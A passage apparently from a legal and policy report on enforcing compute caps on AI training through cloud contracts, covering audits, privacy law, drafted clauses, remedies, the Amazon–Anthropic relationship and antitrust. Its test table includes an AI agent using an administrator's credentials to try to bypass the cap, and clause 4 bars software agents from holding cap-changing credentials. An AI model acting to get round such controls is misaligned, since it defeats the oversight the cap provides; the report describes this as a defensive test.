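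For example, a provider with 50,000 chips has 36 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose outside customers used 22 million, the provider's AI team declared 7 million, 3 million were idle and maintenance took 1 million. That leaves 3 million unexplained, enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak performance, or 43% of the cap. An auditor who checked only the AI team's account would miss them. The auditor should also check that the hours reported as idle were actually idle, since a dishonest provider would probably try to hide its use there.

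The auditor needs access that the provider cannot withdraw if the results are unfavorable. The beneficiary should have a say in choosing and replacing the auditor. The auditor should collect delivery records and electricity readings directly from the companies that produce them. If the provider pays the auditor, the contract can set the fee in advance so that it does not depend on the findings. An auditor that also sells consulting to the provider would have a reason to avoid conflict with it.

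Ansari describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, but Brundage and colleagues say it is not yet feasible. Ansari has a more modest standard for governance hardware, which he thinks should make tampering evident because no system can make it impossible. For a provider that supplies itself, sealed meters and logs copied immediately to the beneficiary would also make tampering evident.

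The software used for checking also needs to be inspected. Harack and colleagues hope each side could examine the code and tools the other contributes, so that neither can hide a trick in the test. Cankaya's three-computer design reduces the need for this, since a false result would have to go undetected by all three systems.

### Privacy and the US Constitution

Even simple usage records can reveal a company's plans. A competitor who sees usage jump from 2,000 chips to 20,000 can infer that a large training run has begun. The verifier can limit this risk by keeping the detailed logs and giving the licensor only the total for each period and any warnings.

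In the United States, monitoring raises constitutional questions when the government requires it. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not normally apply to metering that two companies agree on. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines what would happen if a law required cloud companies to monitor their customers.

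Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment probably wouldn't protect usage figures. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*, and Lu considers records of purchased computing similar.

Encrypted code and data are different, Lu argues, because customers who encrypt their files can reasonably expect privacy, much as if they had locked them in a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not create a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Supreme Court's later decisions on mobile phones favour Lu's view, because they give weight to how much private information digital records contain. But Lu notes that courts had not settled the question for data stored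 in the cloud.

Whether the law requires cloud companies to search or only to report would also matter. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned for images of child abuse. The law required Google to report images it knew about but not to search for them. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that reports a training run it knows about probably remains a private party. If a law made it search customers' data for dangerous training runs, courts might treat it as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment.

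If an automatic classifier flags a job and an official opens the customer's data before any employee has looked at it, the official may learn more than the company did. In cases about flagged images, appeals courts have disagreed on whether this requires a warrant.

The government might reply that customers consented by accepting the terms of service. Courts also disagree about the effect of such terms. One court accepted Microsoft's terms as consent to a search of cloud files, while another held that a provider's right to read emails did not remove the user's expectation of privacy. The argument for consent is stronger if the provider clearly tells customers exactly what it will measure and share.

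Cloud companies could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu expects courts to allow mandatory reports of plain facts, such as the time and size of a training run. It is less clear that the government could require companies to judge whether a model could be used maliciously, because that is an opinion. Lu thinks an order to write decryption software would probably be unconstitutional, on the view that code is a form of expression.

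A government takes the least legal risk if it requires only a count of allocated chips, which it can do even if every customer uses confidential computing. If it also requires providers to hand over model weights and training data so that officials can re-run training, it should expect a legal challenge.

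## Drafting the covenant

Even a well-designed compute cap can fail if the contract is badly drafted. The provider may owe the customer a duty to keep the machines running that conflicts with its duty to stop them, or a later order for more chips may take precedence over the cap. The drafter therefore has to fit the covenant to the existing cloud contract between the customer and provider.

### What cloud contracts say now

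CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, has filed redacted copies of two of its large customer contracts with the US securities regulator. They are its *Master Services Agreements* with Meta, dated December 2023, and with OpenAI, dated May 2025. In the published text, neither contract caps the customer's total compute or lets an outsider audit it.

Smaller customers usually accept standard terms. AWS (2026) and NVIDIA (2025) publish such terms for their cloud services, and SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) cover an online marketplace for time on AI chips.

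| Contract | When the provider may suspend service | What the provider may change alone |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | Only on listed grounds, such as a court order or unpaid fees | Hardware, if the replacement is equivalent |
| CoreWeave and Meta | At its discretion for emergency maintenance, security or a government demand, and for unpaid fees | Features of the service |
| AWS | Security risk, material breach, unpaid fees and other grounds | The agreement itself, by posting a new version |
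| NVIDIA | Material breach, legal compliance, maintenance and other grounds | Features of the service |
| SF Compute | Reasonable belief that the customer is in breach, and other grounds | The terms, by posting a new version |

In every row the provider has a right to suspend service but no duty to, so a covenant has to create that duty. The numbered clauses below are invented examples for the running case, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to the agreement's governing law.

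### Definitions

Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity*, a law firm's guide for customers, warns that cloud contracts often refer to "capacity" without clearly defining it. A covenant that limits "compute used for training" is similarly vague, so the customer can leave out failed runs and synthetic data generation, or assume low utilisation. SF Compute's marketplace listings are more precise. They give the number of servers, machine type, start time and duration, which is nearly all a provider needs to calculate compute on the assumption that the machines run at peak speed.

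> *Illustrative clause 1.* "Counted Compute" means, for each Accelerator, its speed in Schedule A multiplied by the number of seconds for which the Provider allocates it, whether busy or idle. Schedule A lists 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second for an H100. The Provider shall not allocate any type of chip not listed in Schedule A.

The last sentence is there because providers often reserve broad rights to retire machine types and upgrade their infrastructure, as Morgan Lewis notes. Without it, the provider could install faster chips and keep counting them as H100s.

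A licensor that wants protection against a switch to 8-bit numbers should list the higher 8-bit speed and leave the cap unchanged. That would halve the accelerator-hours the customer may use, so the customer will probably resist it. Raising the listed speed and the cap by the same factor would achieve nothing, because the customer would get the same hours as before.

### Amount and period

"The Customer may use 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP per year" does not specify when a year begins. If it means a calendar year, the running cluster could use one year's allowance in the last two weeks of December and the next year's in the first two weeks of January.

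> *Illustrative clause 2.* From 00:00 UTC on 1 February 2027 to 24:00 UTC on 31 January 2028, the Customer Group shall not use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Counted Compute (the "Cap") or hold more than 20,000 Accelerators at once. Free and discounted use counts in full. Unused allowance expires at the end of the period.

### The aggregation rule

If the cap applies to "the Customer's account", a subsidiary can open another account that the cap doesn't cover. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI already lets OpenAI's affiliates place their own orders.

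The definition of an affiliate also needs care. OpenAI's contract requires ownership or control of more than 50% of the votes, while Meta's requires 50% or more. A joint venture with two equal owners would therefore probably be an affiliate under Meta's contract but not under OpenAI's.

> *Illustrative clause 3.* "Customer Group" means the Customer, every company that controls, is controlled by or shares a controlling owner with the Customer, and anyone who uses Accelerators on behalf of any of them. Control means holding 50% or more of the votes or the power to direct management. All use by the Customer Group, at every provider and on its own hardware, counts toward one Cap. The Customer Group shall use only the providers and sites in Schedule B.

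The covenant should also cover resale, since SF Compute may authorise customers to resell time they have not used. The customer should get the allowance back only after the provider confirms that the buyer is outside the Customer Group. Otherwise the customer could sell the time to its own contractor and still get the allowance back.

### The ban on customer override

AWS and NVIDIA both forbid customers to use their services in ways intended to get around usage limits or quotas, and NVIDIA also forbids them to bypass technical controls. A drafter might borrow this language and write "The Customer shall not circumvent the Cap", but it is safer to forbid the customer to have access to the provider's control for lifting the cap. An administrator who uses that control is using the service as designed, and could plausibly deny circumventing anything.

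> *Illustrative clause 4.* No member of the Customer Group, and no person or software agent acting for one, shall hold a credential that can change the Cap, the remaining balance, the meter or the list of accounts, or restart Accelerators that the Provider has stopped. The Provider shall not issue such a credential to any of them.

AWS forbids customers to transfer their log-in credentials to another company. If the parties want a verifier to hold the management account, the verifier should therefore open that account in its own name rather than take over the customer's log-in.

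### The provider's duty to enforce

The wording "The Provider may suspend the Services if the Customer exceeds the Cap" lets the provider keep serving a valuable customer that exceeds the cap. Changing "may" to "shall" is not enough if the cloud contract forbids the suspension. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lists the permitted grounds for suspension, and exceeding a compute cap is not among them, so CoreWeave could breach the contract by enforcing one. Putting the cap in CoreWeave's acceptable use policy would not solve this, because CoreWeave has agreed not to terminate the contract when OpenAI violates that policy. Termination would be too slow in any case, since CoreWeave must normally keep the service running for a transition period afterwards.

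The order of precedence among contract documents can also defeat the duty. In both CoreWeave contracts, an order form outranks the main agreement. If OpenAI had a cap in its main agreement and then ordered another 10,000 chips, it could argue that the new order entitled it to use them without limit. NVIDIA ranks the order form last.

> *Illustrative clause 5.* The Provider shall deduct Counted Compute from the Cap in blocks of up to six hours before the Customer Group uses it. When no allowance remains for another block, the Provider shall stop the Accelerators when the current block ends and shall not restart them in this period unless the Cap rises under clause 10. The stop does not breach any agreement between the Customer and the Provider, and rent remains due. This clause prevails over every such agreement, order form and policy, whatever its date.

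The sentence on rent matters because, under OpenAI's contract, fees stop during most suspensions. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the provider earns $960,000 a day from the running cluster, so it has a strong incentive to find a reason not to stop it. The provider's lenders may care as well. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS*, a law firm's guide to renting AI chips, explains that lenders closely examine termination and suspension rights because customers' payments service the debt. A customer that keeps paying for idle machines will reasonably ask for the right to return them early or resell the time to outsiders.

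### The authoritative meter

A clause under which "the Provider's records determine use" lets the provider choose among several sets of records. Under its *Terms of Service* (2022), for example, CoreWeave bills most services monthly in arrears, so an invoice could arrive weeks after the use it covers. CoreWeave also settles disputes itself, in good faith, from its logs and other information, which the customer may audit. A licensor would have no part in that process.

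> *Illustrative clause 6.* The Provider's allocation log is the authoritative record of Counted Compute. If its newest entry is more than 60 minutes old, the Provider shall assume that 20,000 Accelerators are in use until the log is current again. If any party disputes the count, the Verifier shall decide within 12 hours, and the disputed count applies until the Verifier decides.

The covenant should also expressly allow the provider to keep this log. OpenAI's contract lets CoreWeave collect statistics only about its own performance. These include capacity utilisation, but they must not allow anyone to discover OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI could argue that a daily total reveals its training plans. Meta's contract gives CoreWeave more freedom to monitor use, but does not let it use statistics that identify Meta.

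### Audit access

Confidentiality is the most likely obstacle to an audit. OpenAI and CoreWeave agreed to treat even the existence of their contract as confidential. If the covenant promises only "reasonable access to relevant records", the provider can refuse almost any request by citing such a duty.

> *Illustrative clause 7.* Within two business days of a request, the Provider shall give the Verifier read-only copies of the raw allocation log, the matching invoices and the electricity readings for every site where it serves the Customer Group, including unallocated hours. The Customer and the Provider consent to this disclosure despite any duty of confidentiality. The Verifier shall give the Licensor only totals and evidence of suspected breaches. The Provider shall keep the records for three years after the Cap expires.

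Other tenants at the same sites have not consented, so the provider may have to replace their names with codes. The verifier can still add up the hours, but it will need a way to check that no coded tenant is a member of the Customer Group.

### Notice

A clause reading "The Provider shall promptly notify the Licensor of any excess" requires a warning only after the breach. Contracts may also allow time for delivery. Both of CoreWeave's contracts let it treat an email to the customer as received 24 hours after sending it, which is far too slow when the cluster is still running.

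> *Illustrative clause 8.* Every hour, the Provider's systems shall send the Cap, the total used and the time of the newest log entry to the Licensor, the Verifier and the Customer. The Provider shall telephone their duty officers when the total reaches 50%, 80% and 95% of the Cap. If two hourly messages in a row fail to arrive, the Provider shall treat the meter as failed. No duty to stop depends on anyone receiving a notice.

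At full speed, the customer has 2.9 days left after the 80% call and about 17 hours after the 95% call.

### Exceptions

An exemption for "inference and emergencies" is dangerous because the customer would decide what belongs in each category. Even a small exemption can allow more compute than the cap does. At 40% utilisation, 2,048 H100s do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than twice the 10²⁵ FLOP of training the licensor meant to allow. If the parties exempt that many chips, they should at least require the isolated groups described earlier.

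> *Illustrative clause 9.* Only the following use is exempt from the Cap: (a) up to 2,048 Accelerators, in isolated groups of 128, that are used only to answer requests from users outside the Customer Group; and (b) work lost because the Provider's hardware failed, up to 3% of the Cap in total, once the failure is confirmed from the Provider's maintenance log. Accelerators under (a) do not count toward the limit of 20,000. A failure of the meter, the network or the control plane does not excuse the Provider from stopping the Accelerators.

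The final sentence deals with force majeure, the usual excuse for events beyond a party's control. In OpenAI's contract, such events include electrical, internet and telecommunications outages that a party cannot reasonably work around. A provider with a similar clause might claim that a broken connection prevented it from stopping the cluster. It would not need that excuse if timers stopped the machines whenever a renewal did not arrive.

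A real emergency can still justify more computing, for example if the customer has to retrain a model to remove a dangerous flaw. The customer should then request a temporary increase of a stated size, so that someone else decides whether to allow it.

### Revising the cap

A clause such as "The parties may revise the Cap from time to time" leaves unclear who has to agree. The worst place for the cap is a policy on the provider's website, because the provider may be able to change it alone. AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026) lists updates on 18 May and 1 June 2026, and AWS treats continued use of its services as acceptance. Those updates covered minor matters, such as a mailing address in Japan, but AWS could use the same power to change more important terms. CoreWeave can likewise revise its *Acceptable Use Policy* at any time by posting a new version.

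A negotiated agreement avoids this if it replaces the standard terms. Google's cloud terms (2026), for example, do not apply to a customer that has signed an offline version for the same account.

> *Illustrative clause 10.* The Cap rises only if authorised officers of the Licensor and the Provider both sign the new amount and its expiry date. If the parties renew this agreement for another year, the new Cap is 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP unless the Licensor signs a higher one. Silence, continued use of the Services and notices on a website do not change the Cap. The Licensor's failure to object to one excess does not permit another.

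Both CoreWeave contracts and NVIDIA's terms contain a general version of the last sentence. The sentence matters here because a licensor that tolerates a small overshoot may later face the argument that it accepted a looser limit.

### Assignment and new providers

Many contracts bind "successors and assigns", meaning whoever takes over a party's rights and duties. But a customer that rents chips from another company has not assigned anything, so the new provider has no duty to apply the cap.

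Takeovers are another gap. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) explains that a ban on assignment may not cover a purchase of the customer's shares or a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer's subsidiary merges into the customer and the customer survives as the same legal entity. Some compute contracts therefore treat any change of control as an assignment. On the provider's side, AWS may assign its customer agreement when it sells its business or reorganises, and is then released from all its duties.

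> *Illustrative clause 11.* No party shall transfer its rights or duties under this agreement, or come under new control, until its successor or new owner signs this agreement. The Customer Group shall not use a new provider until that provider signs, accepts a stated part of the remaining balance and passes the Verifier's tests. Use before the change still counts. Clauses 6 and 7 continue for three years after the Cap expires.

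This clause could make it hard for the customer to be acquired. Under clause 3, the buyer's machines would become part of the Customer Group, and a buyer with 100,000 H100s would use up the cap in less than three days. The parties could agree to count only the acquired business and any work that uses the licensed methods, but they would then need evidence of how the buyer's other machines were being used.

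Mayer Brown advises buyers of AI companies to collect every amendment, order form and side letter, and to look for capacity reservations and binding letters of intent outside the main contracts. A verifier should ask for the same documents, because any of them could give the customer computing power that Schedule B omits.

### Three contract structures

The same clauses give very different protection depending on who signs them and who can change them.

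| Structure | Who can raise or waive the cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in the cloud contract alone | Customer and provider | The licensor may never learn of the change |
| Separate agreement signed by the customer, the licensor and the provider | Licensor, with the provider's signature | The licensor may give in to commercial pressure |
| Instructions held by an independent agent | Whoever the instructions name | Slow to correct if the instructions are wrong |

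A compute cap is quickest to arrange as a term in the cloud contract. But it gives anyone outside that contract little more assurance than the customer's own promise, because the customer and provider can generally amend the contract whenever they both agree, and the customer wants more computing while the provider wants to sell it. Requiring the licensor's consent to amendments may not help if the customer and provider can delete that requirement too. Naming the licensor as a beneficiary might prevent this, depending on the governing law and the wording. The licensor could also make the customer promise in the licence not to amend the cloud contract, but if the customer broke that promise, the licensor would have only a claim for breach after the extra computing had been done.

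In a separate agreement between the two developers, the provider signs as a third party and owes its duties directly to the licensor, so the customer and the provider can no longer release each other from the cap. They should also briefly amend their cloud contract so that it does not conflict with the duty to stop. The provider takes on work and risk for the licensor, which may pay it nothing, so it will probably want a fee and a limit on its liability.

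This structure protects the licensor, but not necessarily anyone else. Even if the public relies on the cap for safety, the licensor can waive it in return for money or computing power.

An independent agent can deal with that problem. The agent would hold the second signing key and follow written instructions about when to use it, much as an escrow agent holds money until both sides of a sale have met their conditions. The instructions might require a certificate from the verifier or, for a cap that serves a public purpose, the consent of a public authority. The customer and the licensor can still waive the cap if they can withdraw the instructions together. But if nobody can withdraw them, a drafting mistake could keep 20,000 chips idle for months, so the agent needs authority to correct a certified miscount. The agreement also has to prevent the customer and provider from replacing the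 agent by themselves. Because the agent doesn't control the machines, the provider still has to agree in writing to reject any increase that isn't signed with the agent's key.

A separate agreement is the best choice for the running case because the cap mainly protects the licensor, who can decide when to relax it. An agent is worth the extra cost if the licensor depends on the customer for money or computing, or if third parties rely on the cap.

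### Tests before the covenant takes effect

The licensor should hand over its training methods only after the verifier certifies that the arrangement has passed every test below. This gives the customer a reason to help fix whatever fails.

| Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Each party separately calculates the use of 20,000 H100s for 350 hours from the same sample log | All reach 2.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
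| The provider lists every account linked to the Customer Group | The list matches the one the customer signed |
| The verifier reads all amendments, order forms, side letters and reservations | None overrides the cap or adds computing that Schedule B omits |
| The customer submits a trial order for 10,000 more chips that does not mention the cap | The control plane refuses to exceed 20,000 chips |
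| The customer's top administrator, and then an AI agent with the same credentials, try to bypass the cap | Every attempt fails and appears in the log |
| The customer and the provider jointly request an increase without the licensor's signature | The control plane rejects it |
| The verifier runs the timed drill at night and on a weekend | The slowest run takes no more than 60 minutes |
| The verifier disconnects the meter | The count continues as if 20,000 chips were in use |
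| The provider sends test warnings outside office hours | Every duty officer answers |
| The verifier requests a month of raw records | The records arrive within two business days and reproduce the provider's total |
| The customer labels a trial training job as inference on machines outside the isolated groups | The job counts toward the cap |
| The licensor and the provider sign a small increase on a test account | The machines restart within the agreed time, and the increase expires on its stated date |
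| The parties simulate a move to a second provider | The second provider starts with the remaining balance, not a new cap |

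## Enforcing the covenant and dealing with conflicting duties

Suppose the provider's log shows that the customer in the running case has used 6.5 million accelerator-hours, which leaves about 520,000 under the cap. But the electricity readings suggest that the customer used another million hours that the log omits. If so, the customer is already 480,000 hours, or 7%, over the cap. The parties have to act before they know which record is right.

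### From suspicion to restart

An illustrative procedure has six steps.

1. The provider sends the verifier copies of its logs, invoices, electricity readings and records of changed settings, and switches off automatic deletion. It does this before warning the customer, who might otherwise destroy evidence.
2. It grants no new blocks of computing time, machines or accounts.
3. It lets running jobs save a checkpoint and then stops them. Exempt machines that serve outside users keep running unless the suspicion concerns them.
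4. It tells the customer and the licensor which accounts and dates are in question, and what the evidence is.
5. The verifier makes a provisional decision on the count within 12 hours. An independent expert or arbitrator settles anything that needs longer.
6. If the customer is under the cap, the provider restarts the machines from the checkpoint and credits the lost time. If not, the machines stay off and the agreed remedies apply.

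If a licensor could freeze a rival's cluster just by alleging a breach, it could use that power to damage the rival's business. The parties should therefore require the verifier to confirm, before any freeze, that there is written evidence of unexplained use above a set amount, such as 1% of the cap.

The third step is the most contentious. A checkpoint protects an innocent customer from losing work and provides evidence of what the customer trained. But it also preserves the benefit of a breach, because the customer could copy it to another provider and continue training there. To prevent this, the provider can save the checkpoint in storage from which nobody can export it until the dispute ends. Running for an extra half hour to save it uses at most 0.14% of the cap.

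Twelve hours is enough to correct an arithmetical error but probably not to trace a million missing hours. If an expert takes three weeks, the customer pays about $20 million in rent for idle chips. The contract could make the licensor compensate the customer if the licensor insists on a long stop and turns out to be mistaken. Similarly, a party that obtains a preliminary injunction in a US federal court normally has to provide security for the other side's losses in case the order was wrong, and English courts usually require a promise to pay such losses.

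### What each remedy can achieve

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stops further use immediately | The customer keeps what it has already trained |
| Smaller future allowance | Recovers the excess from later use | Worthless if the customer does not renew |
| Agreed damages | Spares the licensor from proving its loss | A court may refuse to enforce the sum |
| Termination | Ends the customer's right to use the licensed methods | The customer's engineers still know the methods |
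| Court order | Can forbid the customer to use or copy the model | Slow, and often at the court's discretion |

Suspension should come first because it is the only remedy that works within hours. Reducing next year's allowance suits minor or accidental excesses. But if the parties deduct only the excess, the customer has in effect borrowed computing from next year, which may be what it wanted. In the example, deducting twice the excess would reduce the renewed cap from 1.25 × 10²⁵ to about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

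The cap has to outlast the licence. If terminating the licence for breach also ended the cap, a customer that had already learned the methods could escape the cap by breaching it.

Courts differ in how readily they order a company to keep its promise. English courts normally grant an injunction to enforce an express promise not to do something. In New York, the licensor would generally have to show that money could not adequately compensate for the harm. A clause in which the customer concedes this may help but does not bind the court. In either place, the customer could do a lot of training before a hearing, so a court order is more useful for controlling the finished model than for stopping the training run.

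### Why damages may not undo a training run

The 480,000 excess hours cost $960,000 in rent. The licensor's loss of part of its lead over a competitor is much harder to price. Under New York law, a claimant must prove lost profits with reasonable certainty, which is difficult for products that neither company has launched. English courts sometimes award the fee that the parties would have negotiated for permission. But in *Morris-Garner v One Step* (2018), the UK Supreme Court limited this mainly to cases where the breach takes a valuable asset, such as control over confidential information, and refused it for breach of a non-compete promise. A licensor whose only complaint is that the customer trained too much might therefore be refused the fee too.

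Even a large damages award leaves the model in existence. The customer may have used it to generate training data for a successor, and its engineers remember which experiments worked. A court or arbitrator could order the customer to delete the weights. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a similar remedy in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had to delete models developed from its users' photos. A regulator brought that case under consumer-protection law, so it is only a loose precedent for a private contract.

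### Agreed sums and the rule against penalties

The parties can avoid some of these difficulties by fixing the damages in advance. If the sum is too low, the customer will treat it as the price of a breach. Suppose finishing a model early is worth $20 million to the customer and it expects to be caught half the time. To deter a breach, the sum must exceed $40 million, or about $83 for each of the 480,000 excess hours, which is more than 40 times the rent.

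Whether a court would enforce that sum depends on the governing law. New York courts enforce an agreed sum if it bears a reasonable proportion to the probable loss and the actual loss is difficult to estimate. The licensor could easily show that its loss is difficult to estimate, but the $40 million may not be proportionate to that loss because it is based on the customer's expected gain.

English law gives the licensor more freedom to set a high sum payable on breach. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), such a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the licensor's legitimate interest in performance, and that interest can go beyond compensation. German law is even more permissive between businesses. A merchant generally cannot ask a court to reduce a contractual penalty merely because it is disproportionately high, although the rules on standard terms and good faith still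 apply.

A flat $40 million for any excess would be risky in New York or England, because the customer would owe it even if a timer stopped the cluster just one hour late. A rate of $20 per excess chip-hour would come to $400,000 for that hour and $9.6 million in the example. This rate is easier to defend but too low to deter the breach by itself, so the licensor would still need the other remedies.

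### Amazon's interest in Anthropic

A real provider, unlike the one described so far, may have several reasons to hesitate before following the procedure. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates them, although nothing in the published accounts suggests that their contract contains a compute cap.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technologies over ten years and secure up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. More detail emerged on 26 October, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. According to Mint, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion through April 2036 and pay Amazon the difference if it spends less. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks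 to humanity* gives May 2026 as the start, so the minimum averages about $11 billion a year.

Amazon also owns part of its customer. Mint reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion, with an option to invest $20 billion more, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Both total $33 billion, so the accounts may differ only in whether they count one $5 billion instalment as already paid.

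Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the share sale, or 23.8% if all its convertible notes became shares, according to an amended filing of 17 November described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic expected to set the share price between $70 and $78. Amazon has no vote or board seat, but each $1 change in that price would change the value of its stake by about $1.9 billion. If a stopped training run lowered the price by $7, Amazon would lose about $13 billion on paper, more than a year's average minimum payment.

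Anthropic has to pay any shortfall below the minimum, so Amazon would receive its $110 billion even if a cap kept the machines off. It would save electricity and lose only the revenue above the minimum. A purchase commitment of this kind can therefore make a provider more willing to enforce a cap, while a shareholding makes it less willing.

Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. A provider that competes with its customer might stop it too readily as well as too late. That is a strong reason to let an outside verifier decide when the cap applies.

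### When a cap meets a minimum purchase

The cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP lets the customer in the running case use about 7 million accelerator-hours a year, which cost $14 million. If its cloud contract requires it to buy at least $20 million of training capacity a year, it will still owe $6 million when it reaches the cap, but it may not use the 3 million hours that money would buy.

The customer can keep both promises by paying $6 million for 3 million hours it doesn't use. But since it owes that money anyway, using those hours would cost it nothing more, and would take it 43% over the cap. A minimum purchase thus increases the customer's temptation to break the cap, even though it reduces the provider's.

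The parties could deal with the $6 million in several ways.

| Term in the cloud contract | Effect on the $6 million | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The customer owes nothing | The provider loses money by enforcing the cap |
| Deferral | The customer buys the capacity in a later year | The debt grows if the cap stays low |
| Substitution | The customer spends it on storage or exempt inference | It may not need them |
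| Resale | The provider rents the hours to others and credits the proceeds | The price may have fallen |

Release seems fairest to the customer, but it gives the provider a reason to overlook a breach. Deferral works only if the cap will rise. Under the renewal terms in the previous section, the cap halves in the second year and allows only $7 million of training. The customer would then fall $13 million short of that year's minimum and owe $19 million in total.

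Resale is the better solution in most cases. If the provider rented out the 3 million hours at $1.50, it would collect $4.5 million and the customer would owe the remaining $1.5 million, so the provider would still receive its full $20 million. The verifier would have to confirm that the new tenants were outside the customer's group. The customer should get no credit for hours it loses because of its own breach.

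A company like Anthropic could use much of the computing freed by a training cap to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. If a cap halved that share and nothing replaced it, a computing customer planning to spend exactly $11 billion a year would spend only about $7.4 billion and owe $3.6 billion for unused capacity. But Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so moving freed chips to serving them might leave little or no shortfall. A cap on all computing would rule out that substitution.

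Large cloud contracts already contain some termination rights. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic could cancel most of its agreements with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice. According to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, a $34.9 billion contract with the provider Lambda became terminable when a site lease was not secured in time. A release triggered by a compute cap would add a new trigger to this existing type of clause.

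### Liability for a wrongful stop

A provider that stops a customer's computing by mistake may owe far more than a refund. The customer could claim for a delayed product or lost users. Under a contract like Anthropic's, it might also argue that the stoppage was a material breach that freed it from the rest of a $110 billion commitment. A cautious provider would therefore leave the machines running whenever the compute count was in doubt.

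The covenant can reduce the risk by protecting a provider that follows the agreed count in good faith. If the count proves wrong, the provider could refund the rent for the idle time, $40,000 an hour in the running example, and owe nothing more. The protection should not cover a provider that ignores the verifier's decision or cuts off a customer for its own commercial reasons. New York courts would not enforce the protection in cases of gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many limits on liability in a company's standard terms to be reasonable.

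The provider should also pay for failing to stop forbidden use. If it owes $40,000 for every hour of a mistaken stop and nothing for an hour of forbidden use, it will favour the customer in every doubtful case. Making it owe more than $40,000 for each hour of forbidden use would correct this.

### Outsiders and insolvency

A licensor that has not signed the cloud contract may still be able to enforce a cap in it. In England and Wales, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 gives an outsider this right if the contract says so, or if a term is meant to benefit the outsider and the parties did not intend otherwise. Once the licensor has relied on the term, the customer and the provider generally can't remove it without the licensor's consent, unless they reserved the power to do so. New York law lets an outsider sue if the parties intended to benefit it, but many commercial contracts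 expressly rule this out. Members of the public whose only benefit from the cap is greater safety would have little chance of enforcing it in either place.

Insolvency can weaken the licensor's rights even when the licensor has signed the contract. Under US bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company can usually reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. The licensor would then have a damages claim, which is typically unsecured and may recover only a small part of its loss. The law also pauses many actions against a bankrupt company, so a provider might want the court's permission before stopping the machines the company uses. Caps that rely on expiring blocks are somewhat easier to enforce, since the provider only has to refuse further computing that the customer was never entitled to.

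US bankruptcy law overrides many clauses that end a contract because the other side has become insolvent, and UK law restricts suppliers' use of them against insolvent customers. The stop should therefore depend only on the amount of computing used. If the provider fails, its lenders may take over the chips, so the licensor should ask the lenders to accept the cap when they make the loan.

### Competition law

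An agreement between rival developers to cap compute can violate competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint commitment to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required.

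The risk depends on what the parties exchange. In the running case, the customer accepts a cap to get training methods it could not otherwise use. A US court would probably ask whether the cap was reasonably necessary to that licence and weigh the cap's benefits against any harm to competition. If two rivals agreed to train with no more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, with no other exchange, they would find it much harder to explain what their customers gained.

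Lawyers disagree about whether safety would justify such an agreement. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies should have emphasised shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. That approach hardly suits a compute cap, which limits development directly.

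The question had reached the courts by September 2026. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The suit followed Amodei's essay of 12 September. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei used the essay to ask for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss joint limits on pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption.

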